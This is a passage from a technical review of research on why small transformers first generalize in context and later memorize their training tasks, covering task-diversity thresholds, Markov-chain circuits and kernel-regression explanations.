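where $d$ is a distance between predictions. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, their networks came closer to both predictors during training, but they approached the memorizing predictor faster, so the relative distance rose.

For example, suppose the squared distance between the two predictors is 0.30. A network's squared distance to ridge falls from 0.06 to 0.05, while its squared distance to the memorizing predictor falls from 0.30 to 0.23. The network has moved closer to ridge in absolute distance, but its relative distance has risen from 0.1 to 0.2.

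This rise is a real movement towards memorizing. A network's predictions can also contain errors unrelated to either predictor, and training removes them. With squared distances, an error at right angles to the line between the predictors adds the same amount to both distances, so subtracting one from the other cancels the error and leaves the network's position along that line. Raventós and colleagues' measurement mixes this position with the unrelated errors and can therefore miss a slow drift.

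The refutation is weaker on whether the drift ever leads to memorizing. Pools of 256 and 512 tasks are small compared with the thresholds Raventós and colleagues found, which were above 2,000 tasks even in their smaller model. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, a network with 256 tasks moved partway to the memorizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues place these pools above the threshold because their networks still generalized after 100,000 steps. Their regression task also had less noise and longer contexts, so its threshold may be at a different K.

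The curves that level off also weaken the extrapolation by Wurgaft and colleagues, who think networks at every K they examined would probably switch to memorizing if trained long enough. If a network can settle between the two predictors, early movement towards memorizing doesn't show that it will get there. Their evidence shows that networks can drift towards memorizing while their distance to ridge is still falling, but not whether a network trained on many thousands of tasks would ever switch.

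### A preference for simplicity within the context

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, connect ICL to simplicity in another way. Their argument uses prequential coding, a method of compressing data with a learner that improves as it goes. The learner predicts each item from the items before it, and encoding the item takes more bits the less probable the learner thought it was. The total length is

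$$\sum_{i} -\log_2 p\,(d_{i+1} \mid d_1,\dots,d_i).$$

This is also the loss that next-token training minimizes over a sequence. A learner has a short code if it predicts well after seeing only a few items, and simple explanations take fewer items to identify. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that next-token training teaches a network to infer explanations that are both simple and accurate from its context.

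To test this, they trained a comparison network to predict an item that had already appeared in the context instead of the next new one. They made both networks compress the context into a short summary so that the comparison network couldn't look up the answer. On regression tasks and a code-breaking game based on Mastermind, the network trained on new items made better predictions from short contexts. The two performed equally well with long contexts, where overfitting is less of a risk. When the true curve was a cubic, the comparison network fitted unnecessary higher-order terms to 15 noisy points.

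Wurgaft and colleagues cite the work of Elmoznino and colleagues as reaching a conclusion similar to theirs, but the resemblance is limited. Elmoznino and colleagues study the simplicity of what the network infers from one context, whereas the switch to memorizing depends on the complexity of the strategy stored in the weights. With a finite pool of tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest next-token loss and therefore the shortest code for the training sequences, so the training objective alone would favour it from the beginning.

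The two accounts fit together if the code also includes a description of the learner. Encoding $n$ training sequences then takes $nL + C$ bits, with the loss also in bits, and memorizing gives the shorter total when $n\,\Delta L > \Delta C$. Apart from the units, this is the rational-inference formula with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. But next-token training minimizes only $nL$. Elmoznino and colleagues include the learner's description length in their bound and hope that training on many datasets will keep that length low. They also suggest adding pressure for simpler learners, which would be unnecessary if the loss already provided enough.

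They also show that a good learner for one set of tasks may fail on another. GPT-4, a 2023 language model, did worse on the code-breaking game than a rule that based its predictions only on how often each answer had occurred in the context. A small network trained on the game did far better.

### Predictable environments and the cost of learning

Whether ICL or IWL works better depends on how predictable the data are. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) borrow this idea from evolutionary biology in *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, later retitled *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. ICL is like a flexible response to the environment, such as the protective helmet a water flea grows when it detects the chemical traces of a predator. IWL is like a fixed trait, such as the species' song that some songbirds develop even in isolation. Biologists expect flexible responses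 to evolve when the environment changes often and gives reliable cues, and fixed traits to evolve when it is stable.

Ku and colleagues varied the stability of the environment and the reliability of the cue separately. In their Omniglot task, each of 1,623 characters had one of two labels, which could flip between training batches. Stability was the probability that a label stayed the same. The context contained the query's character with a label that was sometimes wrong, and reliability was how often that label was correct. In a regression task, the network used ten noisy examples to predict points on a sine wave that drifted between batches.

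For sine waves, greater stability steadily weakened ICL, which dropped sharply as the wave stopped changing. Reliable cues strengthened ICL, mostly when stability was low. On Omniglot, reliability mattered most until the labels were almost perfectly stable (a correlation of about 0.95 between consecutive batches). ICL fell sharply at perfect stability, except when the cues were perfectly reliable.

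A rough calculation explains why stability had so little effect on Omniglot at first. With 128 sequences per batch, each character is the query only about once every 13 batches. At a correlation of 0.95, a network that perfectly remembered the last label it had learned for a character would still be wrong about a fifth of the time. A context label that is correct 90% of the time would be wrong less often. At a correlation of 0.999, the remembered label would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The biological comparison therefore also comes down to comparing the errors of the two strategies, but it adds the possibility that remembered labels go out of date.

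In terms of the rational-inference formula, stability and reliability determine the loss gap. Learning cost, which Ku and colleagues measure by accumulated training loss, plays a similar role to complexity. It is again a prequential code length, this time for the training set. Because it is measured on a real transformer, it captures difficulties that the size of a Python program can miss. But it is also nearly a measure of learning speed, so we would expect the strategy with the lower learning cost to appear first. The experiment with only 100 Omniglot characters is more convincing because it changed the learning cost directly.

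### How much the close fit explains

That experiment, in which recall came first, bears on the weakest part of Wurgaft and colleagues' account, its use of code length to measure how hard a strategy is for a transformer. In three of their classification maps, networks with small pools also memorized when the formula predicted otherwise. The compressed programs for memorizing and copying were about the same size, but memorizing a few items was evidently much easier for the network.

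To correct this, they multiplied the size of the copying program by five in those three maps. The formula then fit well but still underestimated memorizing for some small pools. They disclose the change and call their complexity measure a crucial limitation. The compressed files also leave out the software library that both predictors use, so an operation that is short to write but hard for a transformer counts as simple.

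Fitting the parameters may hide other mismatches. The held-out networks came from the same maps as those used for fitting, so most of the tests only checked interpolation. The long urn runs tested extrapolation, and their late switches departed from the prediction. The fitted $\beta$ also falls as the MLP gets wider, so the formula can't predict the behaviour of a new architecture without new training runs. Measuring $\alpha$ from the loss curve, instead of fitting it to the switch, would test the assumption behind it more strictly.

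The account explains strategy choice by a tradeoff between loss and complexity and deliberately leaves out the mechanism. This lets it cover cases that an explanation based on induction heads can't. The urn networks, for example, had a single attention layer and never formed induction heads, yet they generalized and then memorized. But the formula has no terms for particular circuits, so it can't predict that penalizing the MLPs preserves ICL while penalizing the attention layers doesn't. It also gives two networks that differ only in their random seed the same odds, so it can't explain why Nguyen and Reddy's networks split into two groups near the threshold.

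*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* derives transience without fitting any training curves. It treats the generalizing predictor as an incomplete version of the memorizing one, so the two predictors would be poor candidates for rival hypotheses.

Restricting the choice to two hypotheses also makes it hard to explain the hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues found in 2025. No fixed average of copying and recalling reproduces it, because recall would still contribute the right label when the context lacked it. Wurgaft and colleagues expect more predictors to be straightforward to add, and they suggest the Markov-chain task, which has four, as the next case. Gibson and colleagues find two boundaries between memorizing and generalizing in that task.

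## Two thresholds in Markov-chain tasks: learning speed and storage

Nguyen and Reddy's classification networks could have stored more labels both below and above the task-diversity threshold, so learning speed, not storage, determined whether they memorized. Gibson and colleagues argue that both limits matter in the Markov-chain task, but at very different pool sizes. Below about 94 chains, memorization develops so quickly that the network never learns to predict new chains well. Above about 7,000 chains, the network seems unable to memorize at all. In between, it generalizes first and memorizes later. They measured the lower threshold directly and supported it with interventions, but they extrapolated the upper one, which makes it harder to say whether a network trained on a finite pool can generalize indefinitely.

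### Four ways to predict the next state

In Park and colleagues' task, each of the K chains is a table with one row of next-state probabilities for each of the ten states.

The four strategies either memorize these chains or generalize, and use the frequencies either of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states. The two memorizing strategies differ in how they weight the stored chains. With single states, the weight of chain $k$ is proportional to

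$$\prod_j p_k(s_j),$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the long-run frequency of state $s$ in that chain. With pairs, it is proportional to

$$\prod_j T_k(s_{j-1}\to s_j),$$

where $T_k$ is the chain's table of transition probabilities. The generalizing strategies ignore the stored chains and count states or pairs in the context.

Suppose there are only two states, A and B, and two stored chains. One chain switches state 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. After the context ABABAB, the four strategies give these probabilities that the next state is A:

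| | Single-state frequencies | Pair frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Generalizing | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Both chains visit A and B equally often, so single-state frequencies don't distinguish them. The five switches make the first chain about 59,000 times as likely as the second, so the pair-memorizing strategy uses the first chain's value of 0.9. The pair-generalizing strategy has only two instances of B followed by A to work from, so its estimate is less extreme.

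With ten states, a longer context can make a memorizing predictor worse on new chains. Park and colleagues found that a new chain is usually further from the nearest stored chain than from the average of all stored chains, so settling on one stored chain gives worse predictions than averaging over all of them.

### The order of the strategies

To find out which strategy a network uses, Park and colleagues shuffled the context, which destroys the information in pairs but keeps the single-state frequencies. They also tested whether the network's predictions on a new chain were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random ones. Gibson and colleagues trained similar two-layer networks for a million steps, on sequences of up to 256 states, and compared their outputs with four ideal predictors. Together, the results give this phase diagram:

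| Number of chains (K) | Order of strategies during training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | single-state generalizing, single-state memorizing, pair memorizing |
| About 94 to 7,000 | single-state generalizing, pair generalizing, pair memorizing |
| Above about 7,000 (extrapolated) | single-state generalizing, pair generalizing |

The change to pair generalizing is abrupt, and above the lower threshold it happens after about the same number of steps for any value of K. The change to pair memorizing is gradual. Park and colleagues saw transient generalization mostly with 32 to 1,024 chains. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from individual neurons in a network's last MLP after the network had returned to memorizing, but not while it was generalizing.

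The complexity of each chain also matters. When Park and colleagues reduced the number of states from ten to two, pair generalizing almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has two free probabilities to store, while a ten-state chain has 90.

### Two circuits that read pairs

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the signal between two components with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The pair-generalizing circuit is an induction head that averages over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

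The pair-memorizing circuit also begins by looking at the previous state, but it then works differently. The first MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole context, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state to predict the next one:

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

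Gibson and colleagues call this structure an encoder-pool-decoder. The encoding has to be nonlinear, because averaging linear encodings would keep only the frequencies of single states.

The decoder uses the summary vector $\varphi_n$ to identify which chain produced the sequence. When Gibson and colleagues inserted this vector from a sequence of chain B while the network was processing a sequence of chain A, the network predicted with B's transition probabilities. Further tests showed that the vector mainly encodes which stored chain is present, not the pair frequencies.

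### The lower threshold: an early lead

At the lower threshold, the competition is between single-state memorizing and pair generalizing. Gibson and colleagues describe the network's output as a mixture of the two circuits' predictions:

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_{\text{gen}} + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_{\text{mem}}.$$

The gate $\vartheta$ lies between 0 and 1. Training raises it when the generalizing circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the memorizing circuit does, and lowers it in the opposite case. The gate also scales the generalizing circuit's gradient by $\vartheta$ and the memorizing circuit's by $1-\vartheta$. If the memorizing circuit predicts better and $\vartheta$ falls to 0.1, the generalizing circuit receives only a tenth of the gradient it would receive on its own.

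If the gate changes faster than the circuits develop, a small early lead grows because the leading circuit gets more weight and more of the gradient, and so improves faster. The other circuit may stop developing, even if it would eventually have been more accurate. An induction head is especially vulnerable because it barely improves predictions until it suddenly forms. Adding chains slows memorization but not the induction head, so the induction head forms first when the number of chains, K, is large enough.

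In Nguyen and Reddy's race model, memorizing slows the attention head only by removing errors the head could have learned from. The gate puts the slower circuit at a second disadvantage. But the gate is an interpretation, because Gibson and colleagues did not locate a component that computes $\vartheta$.

Feedback of this kind should divide networks near the threshold into two groups, and Gibson and colleagues found this split when they trained 64 networks with different seeds at K = 94. Some formed an induction head early, while the others still had none after 50,000 steps. Chance differences in the starting weights can give either circuit an early advantage, which training then amplifies.

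A difference in loss could also explain the threshold, even without a difference in learning speed. As K grows, single-state frequencies become less able to identify the chain, and the ideal single-state memorizing predictor eventually has a higher loss than the ideal pair-generalizing one.

To test the role of speed, Gibson and colleagues slowed the generalizing circuit's learning without changing what the network could compute. They cut to a tenth the gradient that trains the first layer to attend to the previous state, and allowed ten times as many training steps. The threshold roughly doubled. This change affects neither the network's storage nor the losses of the ideal predictors, so the doubling is strong evidence that speed matters.

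They also sped up memorizing by giving the second MLP a learned label for the chain that produced each sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold. The theory predicts a rise, but the label also makes memorizing more accurate, because the network no longer has to identify the chain from the context. Speed alone therefore can't explain the tenfold increase.

### What starts the induction head

An induction head has two parts: attention to the previous state in the first layer, with strength $\delta$, and matching in the second, with strength $\beta$. If each part were useless without the other, the loss near the start of training would depend only on the product $\beta\delta$. The gradient would then be zero when both strengths are zero, so training would not move either one away from zero. Two negative strengths would also give the same loss as two positive strengths of the same size.

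Gibson and colleagues analysed a simplified network without MLPs and found two weak statistical biases that push both strengths up. Averaged over random chains, the state just before the current one is slightly more likely to come next than expected from its overall frequency, so attention to the previous state is slightly useful by itself. Also, a state that often follows the current one tends to occur where the current state has been slightly more common than usual, so matching helps a little even before the first layer has learned to look at the previous state.

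When the network trains only on the prediction at the end of a context of length N, the early growth rates are

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F_1}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\log N}{3N}.$$

Here $F_1$ (about 0.08 for these chains) and $I$ are positive constants that measure the two biases. The matching strength $\beta$ grows faster and determines the waiting time, which is of order N/log N. Doubling the context from 256 to 512 states multiplies this time by about 1.8. Once both strengths are around 1, the loss drops steeply and the induction head forms.

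One test removed the first bias by replacing the second-to-last state with a random draw. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew in proportion to $t^2$ instead of $t$, because its growth depended on $\beta$ growing first.

The scaling law holds only for certain kinds of training. If the network learns from every position in the sequence, the predicted time is of order N/(log N)². When such a network was trained with AdamW, a common optimizer that rescales gradients, the time hardly depended on context length. The law also failed with rotary positional encoding, a standard way of representing positions. The network used to measure the thresholds has all three features. The theory therefore explains why an induction head forms reliably and abruptly, but it doesn't predict how the lower threshold changes with context length.

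### The upper threshold: a wait that seems to diverge

Between the two thresholds, the induction head forms and the network later memorizes. Gibson and colleagues measured the wait $\Delta\tau_K$ from the induction head's appearance until the training loss fell below that of the ideal pair-generalizing predictor, which is impossible without some memorization. The wait grew with K approximately as

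$$\Delta\tau_K \propto (K_2^*-K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^*\approx 7{,}000.$$

By this formula, the wait becomes infinite at 7,000 chains. Going from 5,000 to 6,000 chains halves the distance to this threshold and so multiplies the wait by four. Going from 6,000 to 6,500 multiplies it by four again, and going from 6,500 to 6,900 multiplies it by 25. Far below the threshold, going from 1,000 to 2,000 chains multiplies the wait by only 1.4. These factors apply only to the diverging term, since the fit also includes a linear offset.

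The fraction of chains that a network memorizes provides another estimate. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 below that of the ideal pair-generalizing predictor. Networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains show random differences of about this size. The memorized fraction rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and they extrapolated each curve to its final value. Above about 256 chains, networks memorized only part of the pool, and a straight line through the final fractions reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

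The two estimates agree only roughly. At 5,000 chains, one predicts that the network will memorize nothing, while the other predicts that it will memorize enough to beat the ideal generalizing predictor after a finite training time. Both rely on extrapolation, and the one based on the memorized fraction extrapolates twice, first in training time and then in K.

A storage limit is plausible because the network has only about 91,000 weights, roughly the number of free probabilities in 1,000 chains. 7,000 chains contain 630,000 free probabilities, so the network seems too small to recall them all exactly. This count doesn't predict the threshold, though, because the network could still benefit from remembering the chains imprecisely.

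### Where the storage bottleneck lies

To find the source of the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal model of the memorizing circuit. It gives the encoder direct access to neighbouring pairs, averages the encoded pairs, and passes the average and the current state to a decoder:

$$\varphi_n=\big\langle \text{MLP}_1(x_{i+1},x_i)\big\rangle_{i<n}, \qquad z_n=\text{MLP}_2(x_n,\varphi_n).$$

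Here $x_i$ is the state at position $i$, and $z_n$ contains the scores for the next state. The model has no attention layers and can't form an induction head. Its threshold is the number of chains above which it no longer beats the ideal pair-generalizing predictor on the training chains.

This threshold rose roughly exponentially with the length of the summary vector, as long as the vector had fewer than 100 elements, which is the number of entries in a transition table. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the threshold about tenfold, while adding a second hidden layer to the encoder hardly changed it. Turning the summary into the right transition probabilities therefore seems to be harder than encoding pairs.

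The same circuit can also generalize. With a long enough summary vector and a very diverse set of training chains, the minimal model approached the ideal pair-generalizing predictor without an induction head. It memorized when there were few chains, even if the vector had room for a complete transition table. Gibson and colleagues found the same four phases in the full transformer when they prevented its second layer from matching and made the network wide enough. So a network with an encoder-pool-decoder circuit has not necessarily memorized its tasks.

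The minimal model doesn't fully separate storage from learning speed. Gibson and colleagues trained it for 400,000 steps and counted a pool as too large if the model hadn't beaten the generalizing predictor by then, so a decoder that learns slowly would look the same as one that lacks storage capacity. When the decoder has only one hidden layer, as in the full transformer, the minimal model's threshold is on the order of 100 chains, far below the transformer's 7,000, so the model is more useful for showing which parts matter than for predicting the transformer's threshold.

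### Do two thresholds reconcile speed and storage?

Gibson and colleagues say that their results reconcile the two explanations of task-diversity thresholds. Learning speed can determine whether pair generalizing appears at all (the lower threshold), while storage determines whether it lasts (the upper threshold).

This also explains why experiments on the same task can produce different thresholds. If training stops at a fixed step, the boundary between memorizing and generalizing is the pool size that the network is just beginning to memorize at that step. The boundary therefore moves to larger pools as training continues, as Park and colleagues observed. In regression, Raventós and colleagues found a threshold above which further training no longer pushed networks towards memorizing. That threshold resembles the upper one here, while Nguyen and Reddy's resembles the lower one.

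The reconciliation is less certain outside the Markov-chain task. Nguyen and Reddy's results are compatible with an upper threshold beyond the 50,000 item-label pairs they tried, but provide no evidence for one. Even in the Markov-chain task, the evidence for the storage explanation comes from extrapolation and a simplified model trained for a limited time, whereas the evidence for the speed explanation comes from an intervention in the full transformer.

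### A true limit or a very long wait?

*Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, a workshop paper on the same task, concludes that any generalizing solution is transient if gradient descent can reach a better solution that fits the training distribution narrowly. Generalization can therefore be permanent at finite K only if the network has no such solution or training can't reach it.

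With 7,000 chains, memorizing still gives a much lower loss than generalizing. Not knowing which chain is present adds at most log K to the ideal pair-memorizing predictor's total loss over a sequence, which is about 9 for 7,000 chains. The ideal pair-generalizing predictor has to estimate ten rows of probabilities from 256 states, which by a rough calculation adds about 50 to its loss. Memorizing therefore lowers the total loss by about 45 with 94 chains and about 41 with 7,000. This advantage would disappear only at something like $10^{21}$ chains. If networks stop memorizing at 7,000, the obstacle must be in the network or its training.

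The switching-time formula of Wurgaft and colleagues has no storage limit. They note that the switching time can approach infinity, but only as the loss gap between the two predictors vanishes. If the gap is nearly constant, the switching time grows smoothly with $K$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 0.5, going from 5,000 to 6,000 chains would multiply it by about 1.2 instead of four. These values are only illustrative because Wurgaft and colleagues haven't fitted the formula to Markov chains, but even growth as $K^3$ would give a factor of only 1.7.

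*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* also predicts a finite delay before specialization. In its theory of documents generated from hidden topics, the specialized solution's excess loss is approximately the number of parameters in the data-generating process divided by twice the number of training tokens. With twice as many topics, a network needs twice as many tokens to reach the same excess loss. The theory assumes an ideal Bayesian learner, so it also leaves out a real transformer's limited storage.

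When the pool contains few chains, it is hard to tell whether the wait diverges or grows smoothly. The difference becomes large only at several thousand chains, where training takes longest. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the upper threshold is hard to detect because the loss keeps falling slowly, and that a network that still generalizes might memorize if trained long enough.

A storage limit also doesn't by itself imply permanent generalization. A network with room for 1,000 chains could memorize those and use pair generalizing for the rest. If its predictions on the rest were nearly ideal, it would beat the ideal generalizing predictor at any finite K. The memorized fraction would be 20% with 5,000 chains and 10% with 10,000, and it would never reach zero. Extending its early decline in a straight line would wrongly suggest that memorization stops at some K.

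The upper threshold is a true limit only if something prevents the network from memorizing even a few chains. The shared decoder is one possible cause, because storing one chain may interfere with predictions for the others. All chains are also equally common in these experiments, so no small group is obviously more likely to be memorized. Gibson and colleagues found that the decoder is the main bottleneck, which makes interference plausible, but they didn't test for it directly.

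Existing results show that networks take much longer to memorize larger pools. They also make it plausible that there is an upper limit on the pool size this small transformer can memorize, but they don't yet show that the limit is permanent. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* argues that generalization comes from failing to reach the training optimum. If so, a storage limit could make this failure permanent, while slow learning would only prolong it.

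## Generalization as unfinished memorization: kernel and linear models

Slow learning can explain why a network hasn't yet memorized its training tasks, but not why it should do well on new ones before it has. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, by Turnbull and Simon, offers an explanation for linear regression tasks. The part of the memorizing predictor that is easiest to learn is nearly the same as ridge regression, so a model that has learned only that part generalizes. They derive this for kernel regression, which generalizes first and memorizes later even though its features are fixed and it has no circuits that could compete.

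### Learning one component at a time

Kernel regression bases its prediction for a new context on how similar that context is to the training contexts. It treats the whole context, including the query input, as one long vector $z$. After training on $n$ sequences, the prediction is

$$\hat f(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} a_m\, k(z, z_m),$$

where $k$ is a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel. Training sets only the coefficients $a_m$. In a neural network, by contrast, training also changes the features, the quantities that the network computes from its input on the way to an answer.

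The order in which a kernel learns depends on its eigenfunctions $\phi_i$, which satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[k(z,z')\,\phi_i(z')\big] = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(z).$$

Averaging an eigenfunction against the kernel changes only its size, by a factor $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue. The function to be learned is a sum of eigenfunctions, and an established theory predicts how much of each one the kernel has learned after $n$ samples:

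$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \zeta}.$$

The cutoff $\zeta$ falls as the number of training sequences $n$ grows, so the kernel learns components with larger eigenvalues first. It has learned 91% of a component whose eigenvalue is ten times the cutoff, and 9% of one whose eigenvalue is a tenth of the cutoff. These fractions add up to at most $n$, so the kernel can learn the equivalent of at most one complete component per training sequence.

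Turnbull and Simon study kernels that treat all directions of $z$ alike. The largest eigenvalues of these kernels belong to low-degree polynomials, so the kernels learn simple products of the numbers in the context before complicated ones.

### Why the low-degree part generalizes

The target is the memorizing predictor at every stage, because that predictor has the lowest expected error on the training tasks. Each polynomial that contributes to it multiplies the query input by something computed from the examples:

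| Degree | Main function of the examples | Statistic of the training tasks that it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (query input only) | mean |
| 3 | $\sum_i y_i x_i$ | covariance |
| 5 | products of two such sums | skewness |
| 7 | products of three such sums | kurtosis |

The sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ is a rough estimate of the hidden vector $w$. Each $y_i$ is $w^\top x_i$ plus noise, so $y_i x_i$ points along $w$ on average, whether or not $w$ is in the training pool. A kernel that has learned up to degree three can therefore handle new tasks.

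The higher degrees depend on skewness, kurtosis and further statistics called cumulants. These are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, which is fully described by its mean and covariance. The wide task distribution is Gaussian, but a finite pool drawn from it is not exactly Gaussian, and the memorizing predictor uses the difference. Turnbull and Simon prove that replacing the pool in the memorizing formula with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives ridge regression with that mean and covariance.

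The earlier example with two stored slopes, +1 and −1, shows how this works. For one data point at $x = 1$ with noise variance 0.25, the memorizing estimate of the slope is $\tanh(4y)$. The straight line that best approximates this function on the training data is $0.8y$, which is exactly the ridge estimate. Adding a cubic term, which has degree seven once the inputs count, gives about $1.23y - 0.20y^3$. For $y = 0.4$, the stages look like this:

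| Part learned | Estimated slope | Squared error on the two training slopes | Squared error on new slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean task only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Up to degree three | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Up to degree seven | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Complete memorizing predictor | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

The error on the training slopes falls at every stage, while the error on new slopes falls and then rises. The value of 0.79 overshoots because the cubic term becomes very large for steep slopes, which the training data did not contain. The learner keeps improving its approximation to a single function throughout the example, without switching from one strategy to another.

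### Three phases, and how much of them experiments reached

The main example in the paper has 5-dimensional tasks, a context length of N = 7 and K = 16 tasks. The kernel first predicts from the average of the 16 training tasks. It then learns the degree-three part and comes close to ridge regression. Finally, higher-degree terms move its estimate towards the nearest training task, and the error on new tasks rises to that of the memorizing predictor.

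Turnbull and Simon trained kernels on up to 50,000 sequences and used the theory to calculate the rest of the curve, out to $10^{12}$ sequences. Theory and experiment agree closely where they overlap, but the experiments stop before the memorization phase.

The example also made generalization easier by using a special kernel without most of the irrelevant polynomials and by adjusting each context so that $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ was proportional to the identity matrix. With such inputs, ridge regression is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the degree-three part can match it exactly. In ordinary contexts, the degree-three part captures only a fraction N/(N + d + 1) of ridge regression, where N is the number of examples and d is the dimension. This is 54% for 7 examples in 5 dimensions and 64% for 16 examples in 8. A term of degree five would raise these figures to about 75% and 85%, but at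 that degree the kernel usually also learns the skewness of the pool, which worsens its predictions on new tasks.

To observe memorization, they used random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. These networks therefore approximate kernel regression, but they can process far more data. With 8 tasks in 4 dimensions and a context length of 5, the degree-three part developed between roughly $10^5$ and $10^6$ sequences, and the error on new tasks dropped. After about $10^7$ sequences, the degree-five part began to grow, and the error rose again. This is direct evidence that transience can occur without any change in a model's features.

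The theory behind the curves rests on approximations. The method for finding the eigenfunctions assumes that the kernel gives rapidly decreasing weight to higher degrees. Turnbull and Simon sketch a proof of the method and check it numerically on four kernels, but haven't proved it in general. The learning-curve formula assumes that eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables, which fails for one-dimensional tasks. Their estimate of the data needed for the degree-three part, about N²d²/2 sequences, looks optimistic. For 4 dimensions and 4 examples it gives 128 sequences, but an exactly solved random-feature model of that size needed about 4,000 just to beat the memorizing predictor on new tasks.

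### How Gaussian or how many?

Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. In their most striking example, four tasks in three dimensions have zero mean and equal variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With a context length of 96, a random-feature network generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and had not begun to memorize after nearly a billion sequences, though this was a single run.

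However, the corners of a tetrahedron match a Gaussian distribution only in mean and covariance. The example therefore suggests the narrower conclusion that a suitable mean and covariance are enough for generalization to appear, while higher-order statistics affect how long it lasts.

Turnbull and Simon tested the second half of this by training 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks in 8 dimensions, with 16 examples per context and no weight decay. Every pool had a mean of exactly zero and an identity covariance. Some pools consisted of ordinary random draws. The others paired each task with its negative, which eliminates skewness, and used an optimizer to reduce the kurtosis to either 30% of its starting value or almost zero.

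All the networks first approached ridge regression. Those trained on ordinary pools switched to memorizing earlier than those trained on pools with reduced kurtosis. Networks trained on pools with almost no kurtosis were still generalizing when training ended after 300,000 steps. The memorizing predictors for the different pools had similar errors on new tasks, so a change in the ideal solution doesn't explain the delay.

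The comparison with ordinary pools does not isolate kurtosis, because those pools also had skewness and the optimizer also reduced the sixth-order statistics of the paired pools. The difference between the two paired pools is better evidence that kurtosis matters. The storage the tasks require also does not easily explain the results. A pool of 128 vectors and their negatives needs half the storage of 256 unrelated vectors, so by the compression measure of Wurgaft and colleagues it should be easier to memorize, not harder.

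The number of tasks still matters. In a random pool, the unwanted cumulants shrink as $K^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves them. The number of tasks also limits how closely a carefully designed pool can match a Gaussian. A pool of 256 tasks has 128 free vectors, which contain 1,024 adjustable numbers. In 8 dimensions, kurtosis has 330 independent entries, which an optimizer can set to zero, but the sixth-order cumulant has another 1,716. By this rough count, the pool can't match a Gaussian at every order, but a larger pool can match it to higher orders.

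The account also doesn't explain the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, above which more training stopped pushing networks towards memorizing, because a kernel eventually memorizes any finite pool of tasks. Turnbull and Simon varied the number of tasks, K, from 1 to 1,024 in random-feature networks and found that generalization improved up to about 64 tasks. But they stopped each run once it had nearly completed the degree-three part, and they estimate that degree five would have needed at least a hundred times as much data. The runs therefore show how K affects the quality of generalization but don't establish whether it lasts.

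### The challenge to circuits and mixtures

If a kernel shows transience, then transience doesn't require competition between circuits, at least in linear regression, because a kernel has no induction head whose growth could stall and no attention layer that two strategies might have to share. Turnbull and Simon also don't need a fitted mixture of two predictors, because in their account the network keeps the generalizing part and adds corrections to it.

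Circuits can matter in a transformer even though they are unnecessary in a kernel. Researchers have located the circuits in several small transformers and changed the outcome by intervening on them. For example, when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of a single attention operation, the threshold between memorizing and generalizing roughly doubled. A theory of fixed features has no counterpart to that operation, so it can't predict this result.

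The kernel account also has trouble explaining sudden onset and random variation between training runs. In the random-feature network, the degree-three part took up to a tenfold increase in data to develop, whereas induction heads often form abruptly after a long plateau. Kernel regression has a single solution for each dataset, so it can't explain why Nguyen and Reddy's networks, which differed only in their random seed, split into two groups.

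A general-purpose kernel would also need far more data than the transformers had. A context of 16 examples in 8 dimensions contains 152 numbers, which form about 19 billion different products of degree six. According to the theory, the kernel would have to learn nearly all of these before reaching the degree-seven term that carries kurtosis. The transformers saw only 19 million sequences during training, yet the ones with partial kurtosis turned to memorizing. They may learn the statistics of the task pool in the order that the kernel theory predicts, but they must learn the higher ones from much less data. Turnbull and Simon acknowledge that learning features makes ICL more efficient.

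*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) measures this advantage in a related setting, where the label is a nonlinear function of the input's position along one hidden direction. It compares a model that applies fixed polynomial features before attention with one that applies attention to the raw inputs and then learns a nonlinear output function. The model with the learned output function typically needed fewer training sequences, but the fixed-feature model could reach a lower error on the training tasks when the task pool was small and data were plentiful.

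The fixed-feature model also needs a context of order $d^k$ to recover a degree-$k$ part of the function, while the other model needs only order $d$ for all parts together. In 10 dimensions, a degree-three part would take on the order of 1,000 examples instead of 10. Training the fixed-feature model's attention weights amounts to linear regression on fixed features, a form of kernel regression, so the result shows how much context fixed features can require.

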